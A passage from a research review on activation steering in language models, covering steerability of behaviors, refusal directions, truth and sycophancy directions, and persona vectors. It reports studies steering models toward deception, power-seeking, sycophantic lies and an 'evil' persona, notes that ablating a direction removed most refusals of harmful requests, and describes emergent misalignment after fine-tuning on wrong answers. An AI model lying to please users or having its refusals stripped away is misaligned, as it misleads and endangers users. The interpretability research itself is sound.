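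They defined the model's preference as its score for the answer that shows the behavior minus its score for the other answer. They measured this at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, fitted a straight line to the results, and called its slope the steerability. For example, if the preference rises steadily from −1 at strength −1 to 2 at strength 1, the steerability is 1.5. A negative slope means that steering toward the behavior lowers the model's preference for it.

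For every behavior, steerability varied widely between questions and was negative for some, meaning that steering had the opposite of the intended effect. For several behaviors, this happened on almost half of the questions.

The answer format explains some of this variation. A vector that only pushed the model toward answer B would seem to work when B shows the behavior and have the opposite effect when A does, as it would for half the questions in a balanced set. Tan and colleagues had balanced the answers when they computed the vectors, but the models were still easier to steer toward one letter, which differed between behaviors, or toward "Yes" rather than "No". These biases explained much of the variation in some sets of questions but left most of it unexplained in others.

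Behaviors that were easy to steer in one model were usually easy to steer in the other, with a rank correlation of 0.77. The researchers conclude that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset rather than the model. Since each behavior had its own set of questions, we can't tell whether steerability depends on the behavior itself or on how the questions represent it.

Whether steering helps can also depend on what the model would have done anyway. Im and Li found that on questions where the unsteered model already favored the intended answer, adding the mean-difference vector lowered the average probability of that answer for all seven behaviors they tested. The drops ranged from 7 to 53 percentage points, with the largest for survival instinct. The vectors still did well overall because they helped so much on the other questions.

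Im and Li conclude that a vector with a positive average effect can harm a large portion of the data, though they report average drops rather than how many questions got worse. They point out that the vector is the average step from the unwanted answer to the wanted one, so it doesn't account for cases where the model already favors the wanted answer. In those cases, adding the vector may push the activation too far. Whatever the cause, strengthening a direction that really controls a behavior shouldn't make that behavior less likely.

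### Which behaviors steer well?

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, compared 50 behaviors in an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. GPT-4.1 scored how strongly each of the model's free-form answers showed the behavior, on a scale from 0 to 100. For comparison, they also told the model to adopt the behavior.

| Group | Examples | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
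| Personality traits | Extraversion, neuroticism | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviors | Deception, manipulation | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Character types | Pirates, vegan advocates | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | Marie Curie, Alan Turing | 51.4 | 89.1 |

A fifth group, style and formatting, gave mixed results. Steering worked well for double spacing, for example, but for capital letters it often did worse than prompting.

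Bas and Novak suggest that steering can amplify dispositions the model already has but can't supply knowledge, such as the details of Curie's life. This is plausible, but their results only partly support it. When they varied the steering strength, character types and style cues reached the highest scores, while personality traits and misaligned behaviors peaked lower. Only the poor result for public figures appears in both comparisons. In general, the behavior grew stronger as steering increased, then weakened at high strengths, so the ranking may depend on the strength chosen.

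They also tested whether behaviors steer better when the positive and negative examples used to compute the vector are further apart. They found no relation, with a correlation of −0.045 across the 50 behaviors. A sample of that size makes a strong relation unlikely but doesn't rule out a weak one. They describe the separation both as a difference between activations and as a difference between the examples' trait scores, so it is unclear which they measured.

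### When the examples disagree

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for a geometric explanation. He used 36 of the same kind of datasets and the same Llama 2 model as Tan and colleagues. For each behavior, he took 250 pairs of activations, where both members of a pair came from the same question with different answers. The steering vector $s$ is the average of the differences $d_i$ within the pairs. Directional agreement is the average cosine between each difference and that vector:

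$$\text{directional agreement} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \cos(d_i, s)$$

Suppose two pairs for one behavior differ by $(3, 1)$ and $(3, -1)$. The steering vector is $(3, 0)$, and the agreement is 0.95. For another behavior, the pairs differ by $(1, 3)$ and $(1, -3)$. The steering vector is $(1, 0)$, and the agreement is 0.32. All four differences have the same length, but the second vector is a third as long as the first because the differences mostly cancel.

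Behaviors with higher agreement had larger average steering effects and fewer questions on which steering moved the preference the wrong way. Overall, this happened on about a third of the test questions, with a range of 3% to 50% for individual behaviors.

Even the most steerable behaviors were far from the ideal of one direction shared by all their pairs. Their individual differences were about twice as long as the steering vector, compared with more than four times as long for the least steerable behaviors. If the differences for a behavior are equally long, their agreement is the inverse of this ratio, which gives a cosine of about 0.5 (an angle of 60 degrees) for the most steerable behaviors and less than 0.25 for the least steerable. The pairs clearly have something in common, though, since 250 unrelated differences would have an agreement of only about 0.06.

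If a model represents a behavior along the same direction for every question, the two activations in each pair should differ mainly along that direction. When the differences point in many directions, the model may represent the behavior differently from question to question, or the questions may cover several behaviors that share a name. In either case, the average difference fits few individual questions well.

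Low agreement alone isn't conclusive, though. In the second example, the model might use only the first coordinate, while the second coordinate reflects irrelevant details of the questions. The vector $(1, 0)$ would then be exactly right despite the low agreement. But if the behavior depends on the second coordinate, which rises in one question and falls in the other, adding $(1, 0)$ wouldn't affect the behavior. Braun's case is stronger because low agreement and frequent backfiring occurred together.

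He also found that steering was more reliable when the two groups of activations overlapped less along the steering vector. He measured this with the discriminability index $d'$, the gap between the group averages divided by the typical spread within a group. If the averages are 2 apart, a spread of 0.5 gives a $d'$ of 4, while a spread of 2 gives a $d'$ of 1 and considerable overlap. Bas and Novak may have found no relation because they appear to have measured only the gap.

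In *Sweep Less, Steer More*, Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026) applied the same index to five behaviors in three newer models. For each behavior, they tried steering at the three layers with the highest $d'$ and kept the best. In multiple-choice tests, this achieved a median of 97% of the improvement available at any layer, and it worked nearly as well for free-form answers. Activations were much less useful for predicting which prompts would respond to steering. The predictions worked only for multiple-choice questions with a high $d'$, and the results for free-form answers were inconsistent.

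### Could the direction be badly estimated?

When steering is unreliable, the behavior may still have a good direction that researchers haven't found. More examples of the same kind would probably not help find it, because in most of Braun's datasets, a vector computed from 150 pairs was almost identical to one computed from 500. But the examples may be unsuitable, or researchers may read the activations at the wrong point.

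The best evidence for this reply comes from *Where Steering Signals Come From* by Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026). They steered three models toward 20 targets, including emotions, writing styles, refusal and mentions of particular things such as coffee. They used the same steering method throughout but varied the text and tokens from which they took the activations. They counted steering as successful if the answer showed the target and remained readable.

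Vectors from the last token of a prompt that asked for the behavior succeeded 48% of the time on average, compared with 20% for vectors averaged over answers that already showed the behavior. The researchers think activations just before a behavior help to produce it, while later ones mostly record that it has happened. They improved the vectors further by subtracting the activations produced by the same final question and unfinished answer without the request for the behavior. In Gemma 2 9B, this raised the success rate of mean-difference vectors from 60% to 86%.

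Braun, by contrast, concludes that the main problem is how the model represents the behavior, not how researchers write the prompts. He computed vectors from seven kinds of prompt, some of which ended before any answer, and none was clearly better than the rest. Vectors for the same behavior pointed in quite different directions, with cosines between 0.07 and 0.86. Yet behaviors that were hard to steer with one kind of vector were usually hard to steer with the others, and each kind backfired on 29–43% of the test questions.

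The two studies are compatible, because Ye and colleagues measured how often steering succeeded, not how often it backfired. They also searched for the best layers and strength for each vector, while Braun used one layer and multiple-choice questions. Braun also found that different vectors often succeeded on different questions, which supports the reply, because a question on which one vector backfires may respond to another.

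Steering can also fail because it is applied at the wrong layer. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, studied simple concepts with one-word answers, such as the country a capital belongs to. In the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B, a small trained network could often recover the right answer from the activations, but the model's own output step could not recover it from the same activations. Steering had no effect in those layers, but it worked in later layers where the output step could recover the answer. Across 24 concepts, steering had a larger effect when the output step recovered the concept more accurately, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. A failure to steer at one layer therefore doesn't show that the concept is missing from that layer.

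Adding the same vector to every activation may also be too simple. *Curveball Steering* (2026) tested a nonlinear alternative on four behaviors in two small models. In a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the nonlinear method raised the probability of power-seeking answers by up to 47 percentage points, compared with 16 for ordinary steering. It also did better on two of the other behaviors, but slightly worse on corrigibility.

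Unreliable steering is evidence that the tested vector does not control the behavior by itself. It is weak evidence that the behavior is spread throughout the network, because a small set of components could implement the behavior in a nonlinear way that no single direction captures.

### Is refusal typical?

A single direction works unusually well for refusal of harmful requests. In Im and Li's multiple-choice tests, steering worked best for refusal and corrigibility, with 90% accuracy each. Accuracy for wealth-seeking was only 62%, where guessing would give 50%. Billa found almost perfect separability (0.988) along the refusal direction at the middle layer of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. In Gemma, steering toward his factual concepts had failed at the middle layer.

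Refusal may be steered more consistently because refusals are often repetitive, which Labunets linked to compact refusal directions. Refusing is also closer to an on-off choice, as Arditi suggested, whereas power-seeking or flattery can take many forms. But even refusal isn't steerable on every prompt. Where the model already favored the refusing answer, Im and Li's vector lowered that answer's probability by 34 percentage points.

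The success with refusal is therefore poor evidence that other dispositions can each be controlled by a single direction. Researchers would need to test each disposition separately, on prompts with varied topics and formats, and report how often steering backfires as well as its average effect. If steering often backfires, they would also need to try vectors from other sources and layers before concluding that no single direction controls the disposition.

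## Do truthfulness and sycophancy directions each pick out one mechanism?

Researchers were steering language models toward true answers a year before Arditi and colleagues published their results on refusal, and soon tried the same with sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A model may say something false because it repeats a popular misconception or because the user insists on it, and it may please a user by agreeing or by paying compliments. If one direction controlled all the cases of either behavior, that would suggest they share a mechanism, while a direction that worked for only some would suggest that the term groups together behaviors with different mechanisms.

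### The first truth directions

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, trained a linear probe on the output of each attention head in a 7-billion-parameter Llama model to tell true from false answers to TruthfulQA questions. Many probes did no better than chance, but the best reached 83.3% accuracy. They then shifted the outputs of the heads with the most accurate probes toward truth while the model wrote its answers. They scored the answers by multiplying truthfulness by informativeness, because a model can avoid all falsehoods by replying "I have no comment", which this one did more often under strong steering.

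| Direction added to the selected heads | Combined score |
|---|---|
| None | 30.5% |
| Random direction | 31.2% |
| Direction of the probe | 34.8% |
| Difference in means | 42.3% |

The probe's direction best separates true from false answers, but steering with the difference in means worked better. Wang and Veitch later tested this method, and their results with random heads are evidence against the claim that truthfulness is located in the selected heads.

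Li and colleagues also trained a second probe perpendicular to the first. It did better than chance, and they concluded that truth occupies several dimensions. But a second probe can beat chance even if true and false statements differ along only one direction. Suppose activations average $(2, 0)$ for true statements and $(-2, 0)$ for false ones. The first probe may tilt to $(0.8, -0.6)$ because the second coordinate helps it cancel irrelevant variation. Along the perpendicular direction, $(0.6, 0.8)$, true statements still average 1.2 and false ones −1.2, so a second probe can also separate them better than chance.

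In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) studied simpler statements, such as the claim that Denver is in Vietnam, in Llama 2 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They first used whole-state patching, asking a model to judge the false statement that Chicago is in Canada and copying in activations from a run with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago". The verdict changed when they copied activations at the city's name, at the end of the sentence, or just before the verdict. They interpreted the activations at the end of the sentence as representing whether the statement was true. Whole-state patching narrows down which tokens and layers are involved, but not which components.

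They then steered at the end of the sentence, using directions from one topic to change verdicts on another, the meanings of Spanish words. An effect of 1 means that the model accepted false statements as confidently as true ones, or rejected true ones as confidently as false ones. These are the results for the 13-billion-parameter model:

| Source of the direction | Effect on false statements | Effect on true statements |
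|---|---|---|
| Locations of cities, difference in means | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Locations of cities, trained probe | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Likely and unlikely text, difference in means | 0.70 | 0.54 |

The first two directions come from ordinary and negated statements about cities, and both kinds of probe distinguished the true Spanish statements from the false ones about equally well. Again, a probe's accuracy didn't guarantee that its direction would steer the model strongly.

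Marks and Tegmark computed the last direction from nonfactual text that ended in either the most likely word or a much less likely one. As a probe for truth, it did worse than chance on some sets of statements, yet it steered the model's true/false verdicts fairly well. They suggest that it steered well because true statements about Spanish words also tend to be more probable, with a correlation of 0.95 between truth and probability. So a direction can change true/false verdicts in a particular test without representing truth. Marks and Tegmark also say that their simple statements can't be used to distinguish truth from related features, such as being commonly believed.

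### Two dimensions of truth, or a stage in the computation

Probes trained only on affirmative statements often fail on statements that contain "not". Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained this with two directions. They approximate the activation for a statement as

$$a \approx \mu + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P$$

Here $\mu$ is the average activation for the topic, $\tau$ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and $p$ is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general direction $t_G$ always points from false to true. The direction $t_P$ points from false to true for affirmative statements but from true to false for negated ones.

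True and false affirmative statements therefore differ along $t_G + t_P$, while negated ones differ along $t_G - t_P$. A probe that has learned the first direction separates negated statements in proportion to

$$(t_G + t_P)\cdot(t_G - t_P) = \lVert t_G\rVert^2 - \lVert t_P\rVert^2$$

If the two vectors are equally long, the probe can't separate negated statements. If $t_P$ is longer, it gets them backwards.

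The general direction separated true from false statements of both kinds with an AUROC of 0.98. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is chance and 0 means every false statement scores higher than every true one. A detector built on the direction also distinguished lies from honest replies in role-play with 94% accuracy. The same two dimensions appeared in models from several families.

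All this evidence comes from reading activations. Bürger and colleagues leave interventions to future work, so their results don't show that models use either direction. They claim only that truth has at least two dimensions, because true and false statements about cities could still be separated after they removed both directions.

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) measured the two directions at every layer of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. At layer 7, $t_P$ accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and $t_G$ for about 10%. At layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues studied, each accounted for about 33%. By the middle layers, $t_G$ dominated. As the formula predicts, a probe trained on affirmative statements misclassified nearly all negated statements in layers 4 to 10 but classified them well in later layers. Poulis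 and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture captures a transition in the model's processing, not a fixed property of how models represent truth.

Truth directions also varied with the task. True and false statements became separable in early to middle layers for simple facts, but in later layers for arithmetic and counting. A probe trained on claims about how many of two cities are in a given country reached an AUROC of only 0.57 when the list had five cities, although a probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82.

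The truth direction also depended on the prompt. When Poulis and colleagues put the question "Is the following correct?" before simple factual statements, the direction became almost perpendicular to the one found without the question. Different wordings of the question gave similar directions, and including the question helped some probes transfer between tasks.

These results also come only from reading the models' activations, not from steering, in four models with at most 9 billion parameters. The harder statements were longer, so length may explain part of the difference. A model may also compute truth once and encode it differently in later layers, so different directions don't imply different mechanisms. Still, a truth direction found with one layer, task and prompt may not be the direction the model uses elsewhere. For the same reason, the one or two neurons that Ahmad and colleagues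 linked to true/false verdicts may not matter for arithmetic.

### General and specific truth directions

Some studies have found truth directions that work across many topics, and others have found directions that fail outside the topic they came from. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue that both findings can be right, because a model may contain some directions that apply to all kinds of truth, some that apply to several kinds, and some that apply to only one.

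They used statements that were true or false by definition, as empirical fact, by logic, in fiction or as ethical judgments. To collect sycophantic lies, they asked a model a multiple-choice question, then asked it again with a biography of an expert user who preferred another answer. They counted a switch to the user's answer as a lie. In another set, they told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so that a true statement went against what the user expected.

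In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, a probe trained on any of the five kinds of statement worked on the other four. But these probes had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies and on the set with reversed expectations. A probe trained on all the data together worked well on every set, so the fact that one probe fails to transfer doesn't show that there is no common direction.

The researchers then extracted directions of different generality:

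1. They trained a probe on all the domains together, removed its direction from the activations and trained another, repeating this several times. The first five directions separated true from false in every domain.
2. They did the same for groups of related domains, to find and remove directions that only those domains share.
3. They trained probes on what remained in each domain. Most of the resulting directions worked well in their own domain and close to chance in the others.

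In a separate test for partly shared directions, researchers erased all the linear information about one kind of truth and trained new probes on what remained. Each new probe still worked perfectly in its own domain but transferred to only some of the other domains.

The number of directions is hard to interpret. If a probe's direction doesn't exactly match the true difference, removing it leaves part of that difference behind, so repeated removal can extract several perpendicular directions from one feature. A direction that works in only one domain may also reflect quirks of the examples used to find it. Ying and colleagues acknowledge this risk, since a language model wrote most of their statements.

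Their intervention used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 1,024 factual questions. They measured how far steering changed the log-probability of the right answer relative to a wrong answer of the same type. Domain-specific directions raised this gap by 0.05 on average, which increases the ratio of the two probabilities by about 5%. The general direction lowered the gap by 0.07, which reduces the ratio by about 7%. As the researchers say, effects this small mostly change the model's confidence and seldom its answer.

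They offer two explanations for the general direction's failure. It may be a blend of specific directions, which a probe can read but the network doesn't use. Or the test may have been unfair, because the questions were factual and the general direction also reflected examples of sycophancy. The direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm, which favors the second explanation. Either way, the best direction for detecting falsehoods across domains didn't make this model more truthful.

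A toy model suggests why a direction might be good for one purpose and poor for the other. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer transformer on text in which true statements tended to appear with other true statements, and false with false. The network first memorized individual facts and later learned to separate true from false along a direction, because this helped it predict the text that followed. A direction learned this way represents what kind of text the model is reading, and needn't control whether the model's own answers are honest.

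Chat training may also move a model's representation of sycophantic lies away from its representation of other falsehoods. Ying and colleagues found that probes trained on ordinary truths detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in two Llama base models, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the corresponding chat models. In Qwen models, the difference appeared only with a different probe setting. If the pattern holds, a direction that controls one kind of falsehood may not control the other.

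### One vector for sycophancy

Early work on sycophancy treated it as one behavior. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) computed a difference-in-means vector from sycophantic and non-sycophantic answers to multiple-choice questions and added it at every token after the user's instruction. In one example, the user wanted to eat only dessert. Adding the vector made the model call this a great idea, while subtracting it made the model decline to recommend the diet, citing health concerns.

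This vector is still a standard point of comparison, for instance in *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* (2026), and the sycophancy persona vector also uses one direction for the whole trait. But in the dessert example, the steered model both endorses a bad plan and compliments the user on it. One vector could produce both behaviors because they have a common cause, or because the examples used to compute it contained both.

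### Separating agreement from praise

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, tested whether these behaviors come apart. They used arithmetic problems and simple factual statements, most of them adapted from Marks and Tegmark, in which the user states a belief before asking the question. They label the answer by comparing it with the user's claim and with the truth:

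| User's claim about 18 − 12 | Model's answer | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | Sycophantic agreement |
| 6 | 6 | Genuine agreement |
| 5 | 6 | Correct disagreement |
| 6 | 5 | Incorrect disagreement |

Sycophantic praise is exaggerated praise of the user, whether or not the answer is right. The researchers had users introduce themselves as professors so that calling them brilliant for subtracting 12 from 18 would clearly be excessive.

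A model may repeat a wrong claim because it lacks the right answer, so the researchers kept only questions that the model could answer correctly when the user expressed no opinion. The right answer had to be at least 2.7 times as probable as the next most probable answer, and the model had to give it in at least 40 of 50 attempts.

In the early layers of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, the difference-in-means directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement, computed at the end of the response, were almost identical, with a cosine of about 0.99. They began to diverge around layer 10, and the cosine fell to about 0.07 by layer 25 before rising somewhat near the output. The praise direction stayed nearly perpendicular to both throughout. Four other models from the Qwen, Llama and GPT-OSS families showed the same pattern.

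The early layers seem to represent whether the answer agrees with the user, and the later layers whether that agreement is warranted. In a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, agreement could be distinguished from disagreement almost perfectly in the early layers, but 42% of the sycophantic agreement was misclassified as genuine. That error rate fell to 7% in the late layers.

### How selective is the steering?

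Vennemeyer and colleagues then added each direction at one layer at a time and measured all three behaviors. They added the directions for sycophantic agreement and praise, and subtracted the one for genuine agreement. The table gives the average change in percentage points across layers, with the largest change in either of the other behaviors in brackets:

| Steered behavior | Qwen3 30B | Qwen3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B |
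|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic agreement | 16.6 (1.0) | 10.4 (1.5) | 7.1 (0.6) |
| Genuine agreement | 8.7 (0.4) | 4.1 (0.2) | 7.6 (2.2) |
| Praise | 9.3 (0.4) | 3.9 (0.0) | 38.8 (7.9) |

The targeted behavior always changed more than the others, although the last figure for Llama isn't negligible. But the design could have hidden some side effects. Because of the knowledge check, the unsteered Qwen model already agreed with every correct claim and almost no incorrect ones. Steering toward sycophantic agreement therefore couldn't raise genuine agreement, and steering away from genuine agreement couldn't lower sycophantic agreement. We would expect both side effects if the two kinds of agreement shared a mechanism.

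The test on questions from TruthfulQA is more informative, because the researchers didn't apply the knowledge check there. The larger Qwen model began with plenty of false agreement, and steering could move it either way:

| Change to the activations | Agrees with false claims | Agrees with true claims |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.8% | 6.2% |
| Add the sycophantic-agreement direction | 52.7% | 6.3% |
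| Subtract the sycophantic-agreement direction | 45.3% | 6.0% |
| Add the genuine-agreement direction | 50.7% | 9.1% |
| Subtract the genuine-agreement direction | 49.6% | 5.3% |

Steering still changed the two kinds of agreement largely separately, but its effect was weak, even with a multiplier eight times as large as before. Subtracting the sycophantic-agreement direction left more than nine-tenths of the false agreement in place, whereas ablating one direction had stopped most refusals of harmful requests.

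On a benchmark of longer conversations in which the user keeps pressing a false belief, the sycophantic-agreement direction made the model yield 0.26 turns earlier on average, compared with 0.02 for the genuine-agreement direction. The two directions had nearly the same effect on the number of times the model changed its position, which rose by 0.14 and 0.10, respectively.

The evidence on praise has a different weakness. The researchers measured praise by having the model complete a sentence beginning "you are" and using a classifier to judge whether the resulting adjective was positive. They didn't test steering on a realistic benchmark for flattery, because existing benchmarks mainly test agreement. The direction clearly influences which adjective the model chooses, but its control over compliments in ordinary answers is less certain.

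Vennemeyer and colleagues also removed the directions for one behavior from the activations and then tried to detect each behavior. In later layers, a behavior became undetectable only when they removed its own directions. Removing those directions was bound to make it undetectable, because they detected a behavior by its component along one of them. The other behaviors remained detectable, which mostly follows from the directions being nearly perpendicular. Neither result shows whether removing the directions would stop the model from being sycophantic.

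### Could agreement and truth be enough?

Sycophantic agreement could have its own direction without having its own mechanism. Suppose the activation changes by $A$ when the answer agrees with the user and by $T$ when the answer is true, and these changes simply add up. If the four combinations of agreement and truth are equally common, the difference-in-means direction for sycophantic agreement points along $A - T$ and the one for genuine agreement along $A + T$. If $A$ and $T$ are perpendicular, the cosine between the two directions is

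$$\cos = \frac{\lVert A\rVert^2 - \lVert T\rVert^2}{\lVert A\rVert^2 + \lVert T\rVert^2}$$

In early layers, before the model has computed whether the answer is true, $T$ is small and the cosine is close to 1. When $T$ reaches 93% of the length of $A$, the cosine is 0.07, the value Vennemeyer and colleagues found at layer 25.

The same two features could explain selective steering. Adding $A - T$ pushes the model to agree and to say something false. These effects both favor the user's answer when the user is wrong, but roughly cancel when the user is right. Subtracting $A + T$ would likewise reduce agreement with correct claims and leave agreement with incorrect ones mostly unchanged.

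On this account, the model has a feature for agreement and another for truth, and sycophantic agreement is one combination of the two. Vennemeyer and colleagues don't rule this out, and they describe the relation between sycophantic agreement and honesty as an open question. Ying and colleagues found that probes for ordinary truths mostly failed on sycophantic lies in chat models, which counts against the simplest version of the account. Researchers could test the idea by computing a truth direction from plain statements that involve no user and checking whether combining it with a general agreement direction has the same selective effects.

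Praise fits this account less well because its direction is nearly perpendicular to the directions for both kinds of agreement, even in early layers. The case for separating praise from agreement is therefore stronger than the case for separating the two kinds of agreement.

Vennemeyer and colleagues attribute the success of the older vectors to averaging. Let $a$ and $p$ be perpendicular unit vectors for false agreement and praise. If the sycophantic examples contain both, the mean difference is $a + p$, and adding it strengthens both behaviors. Removal works less well, as in the calculation for two kinds of refusal. If an activation contains only $a$, ablating the combined direction leaves half of the component along $a$. A vector that is effective at increasing sycophancy may therefore be poor at removing it.

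### One location or several smaller ones?

If agreement and praise respond to different directions, sycophancy is unlikely to have one location. Removing the praise could leave a model that still tells users they are right. Sycophancy probably has other parts too, since researchers also use the word for emotional validation, mimicry and accepting the way a user frames a question.

But the same evidence supports the localization of narrower behaviors. A direction that changes praise without changing agreement is a better candidate for a specific mechanism than one that changes all sycophantic behavior. It is also more likely than the older vectors to pass tests of whether a behavior can be removed separately.

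It is hard to know how finely to divide these behaviors. Truth directions differ between domains, layers and prompts, and the same may be true of agreement. Any two contrasting sets of examples have a mean difference, so a sufficiently narrow behavior will always seem to have its own direction. To count as evidence of localization, a direction computed from one set of examples should control the behavior in others. The evidence for sycophancy is mixed. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, directions from arithmetic and from general factual claims had a cosine similarity of 0.68, which suggests they share a good deal. For the longer conversations, however, Vennemeyer and colleagues computed new directions from that benchmark's own responses. Their result shows that a similar separation recurs in a new setting, but not that the original directions carry over.

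They also worked only with the residual stream and didn't trace which heads or MLPs write to these directions or respond to them. The finer-grained result therefore still shows only that a single direction can control a behavior, although the behavior is narrower. Because the early layers barely distinguish sycophantic from genuine agreement, trying to remove sycophantic agreement there would probably also make the model less willing to agree with users who are right.

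## What do persona vectors show about character traits?

Vennemeyer and colleagues broke sycophancy into narrower behaviors. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues instead started with broad traits, each described in a few sentences. They introduced persona vectors for traits such as evil, sycophancy and hallucination, which is a model's tendency to invent facts.

Persona vectors have four proposed uses: steering a trait, monitoring it before the model answers, predicting how fine-tuning will change it, and preventing that change. A vector can work well for one use and poorly for another, and the uses differ in how much they show about how a model produces the trait.

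### From a description to a vector

A language model does much of the preparation. Given a description of the trait, it writes five pairs of system prompts, one of each pair encouraging the trait and the other discouraging it, along with questions likely to bring the trait out. Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, describe the remaining steps:

1. The model under study answers 20 questions under each of the ten prompts, which gives 200 answers.
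2. Researchers record its activations at one layer and average them over all the tokens of each answer.
3. They compute the difference-in-means direction between the two kinds of answer.

One of the questions is what to do with a neighbor's lost wallet full of cash. In an example from *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026), the evil answer is to keep the cash and return the empty wallet.

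A second model, GPT-4.1-mini, acts as a judge, scoring each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and separately for coherence. Each score is an average of the numbers the judge gives the highest probability, weighted by those probabilities. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, note that Chen, Arditi and colleagues checked this judge against human ratings. Izawa and colleagues ran their own check, in which three people compared pairs of answers and agreed with the judge 92.8% of the time on traits and 91.7% on coherence. This test was fairly easy because one answer in each pair had scored above 80 and the other between 10 and 30. The coherence instructions require a perfect answer to contain no hallucinations, so a model steered toward hallucination may lose coherence points merely because the steering worked.

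A persona vector depends on the prompts used to compute it. For sycophancy, one prompt instructs the model to agree with the user's opinions even when this makes its answers less accurate, and another instructs it to flatter the user often. A vector computed from both will mix agreement with praise, although Vennemeyer and colleagues found that the two have nearly perpendicular directions.

Which model writes the prompts matters less. In *PERSONA* (2026), vectors built from prompts written by a very small model scored 8.93 on a personality benchmark, compared with 8.39 for simply prompting for the personality. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) used the same kind of prompts to produce vectors for 240 traits, including "dramatic" and "acerbic". Almost any adjective yields a vector, so the existence of a vector is little evidence that the model represents the trait as a unit.

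### Steering a trait

Adding a persona vector usually strengthens the trait, and subtracting the vector usually weakens it. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, subtracted sycophancy and hallucination vectors from three chat models and brought both traits below 6% in all three. The traits had started at 4% to 34%, so some of the reductions were small. Coherence stayed above 89% except when they subtracted the hallucination vector from Llama, which lowered it to 40%.

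Strong steering toward a trait does more damage. Izawa and colleagues told a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to be funny and added the humor vector on top while it explained recycling:

| Steering strength | Humor score | Coherence score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.9 | 78.3 |
| 1.0 | 91.2 | 45.6 |
| 1.5 | 86.9 | 10.7 |
| 2.5 | 55.9 | 0.3 |

At the highest strength, the answer was mostly the word "like". But scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, changed by no more than 0.5% for every trait except hallucination, even at strengths that made the text incoherent. A stable MMLU score is weak evidence that steering does the model no harm, because the test only requires choosing among given answers, and a model can apparently still do that when it can no longer write a coherent paragraph.

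Zeng and colleagues tried the procedure on 53 traits in two models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. They called a trait "natural" if the unsteered model scored at least 70 for it and steering added 10 points or less. They called it "steerable" if the unsteered model scored below 70 and steering added at least 10 points, and "intractable" otherwise.

| Model | Natural | Steerable | Intractable or no vector |
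|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 24 | 28 | 1 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 29 | 18 | 6 |

All nine traits related to carrying out tasks, such as resourcefulness, were natural in both models. Zeng and colleagues suggest that these traits are part of the models' default way of operating rather than separate dimensions. But a trait that starts at 90 can't gain more than 10 points, whatever its vector does. To find out whether such a trait has its own direction, researchers would have to subtract the vector and see whether the trait goes away, but this study only added vectors.

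Zeng and colleagues couldn't get a vector for evil from gpt-oss-20b because the model refused to play an evil assistant, so there were no evil answers to average. They then took the vector from a fine-tuned version of the model and added it to the original. This produced the trait, though the model still sometimes refused in its chain of thought. The original model evidently responds to a direction for evil that the usual method can't extract from it.

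All of this is single-direction control, so it leaves open how many parts produce the trait in ordinary use.

### Monitoring a trait before the answer

Persona vectors can also measure traits. *Neural Transparency* (2025) uses them this way for chatbots that users customize with a system prompt. It takes the activation at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything, and computes its component along each persona vector. It then fits a straight line relating that number to the level of the trait that the prompt was meant to produce.

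As with any probe, predicting a behavior from a persona vector doesn't show that the network uses the vector to produce that behavior. If the prompt says "be cruel", the activation may reflect the meaning of the word "cruel", as it would if the model were about to translate the sentence.

The choice of prompts can also make a persona vector look like a better predictor of behavior than it is. Suppose a model is prompted to be cruel half the time and kind the other half. A vector that separates the two kinds of prompts will correlate strongly with the model's behavior, even if it can't predict which of the cruel prompts will lead to the cruelest answers. It is harder, and more useful, to predict when a model will turn hostile without being prompted to.

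### Predicting what fine-tuning will do

Fine-tuning can change a model's character without anyone intending it. *Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) reports that Chen, Arditi and colleagues found a strong correlation between how far fine-tuning moved a model's activations along a persona vector and how strongly the model showed the trait afterwards. Chen, Arditi and colleagues also proposed projecting the training data onto the vectors before fine-tuning, so that developers could flag a suspicious dataset.

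A persona vector might predict a change in character without causing it. Experiments by Villegas-Suarez and colleagues show where such a prediction can fail. They fine-tuned a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports, sorted into five levels of wrongness. Although none of the answers was harmful in itself, the model began to give misaligned answers to unrelated questions. When the training answers were about mathematics, the share of misaligned answers rose from 4% at the mildest level to over 60% at the worst.

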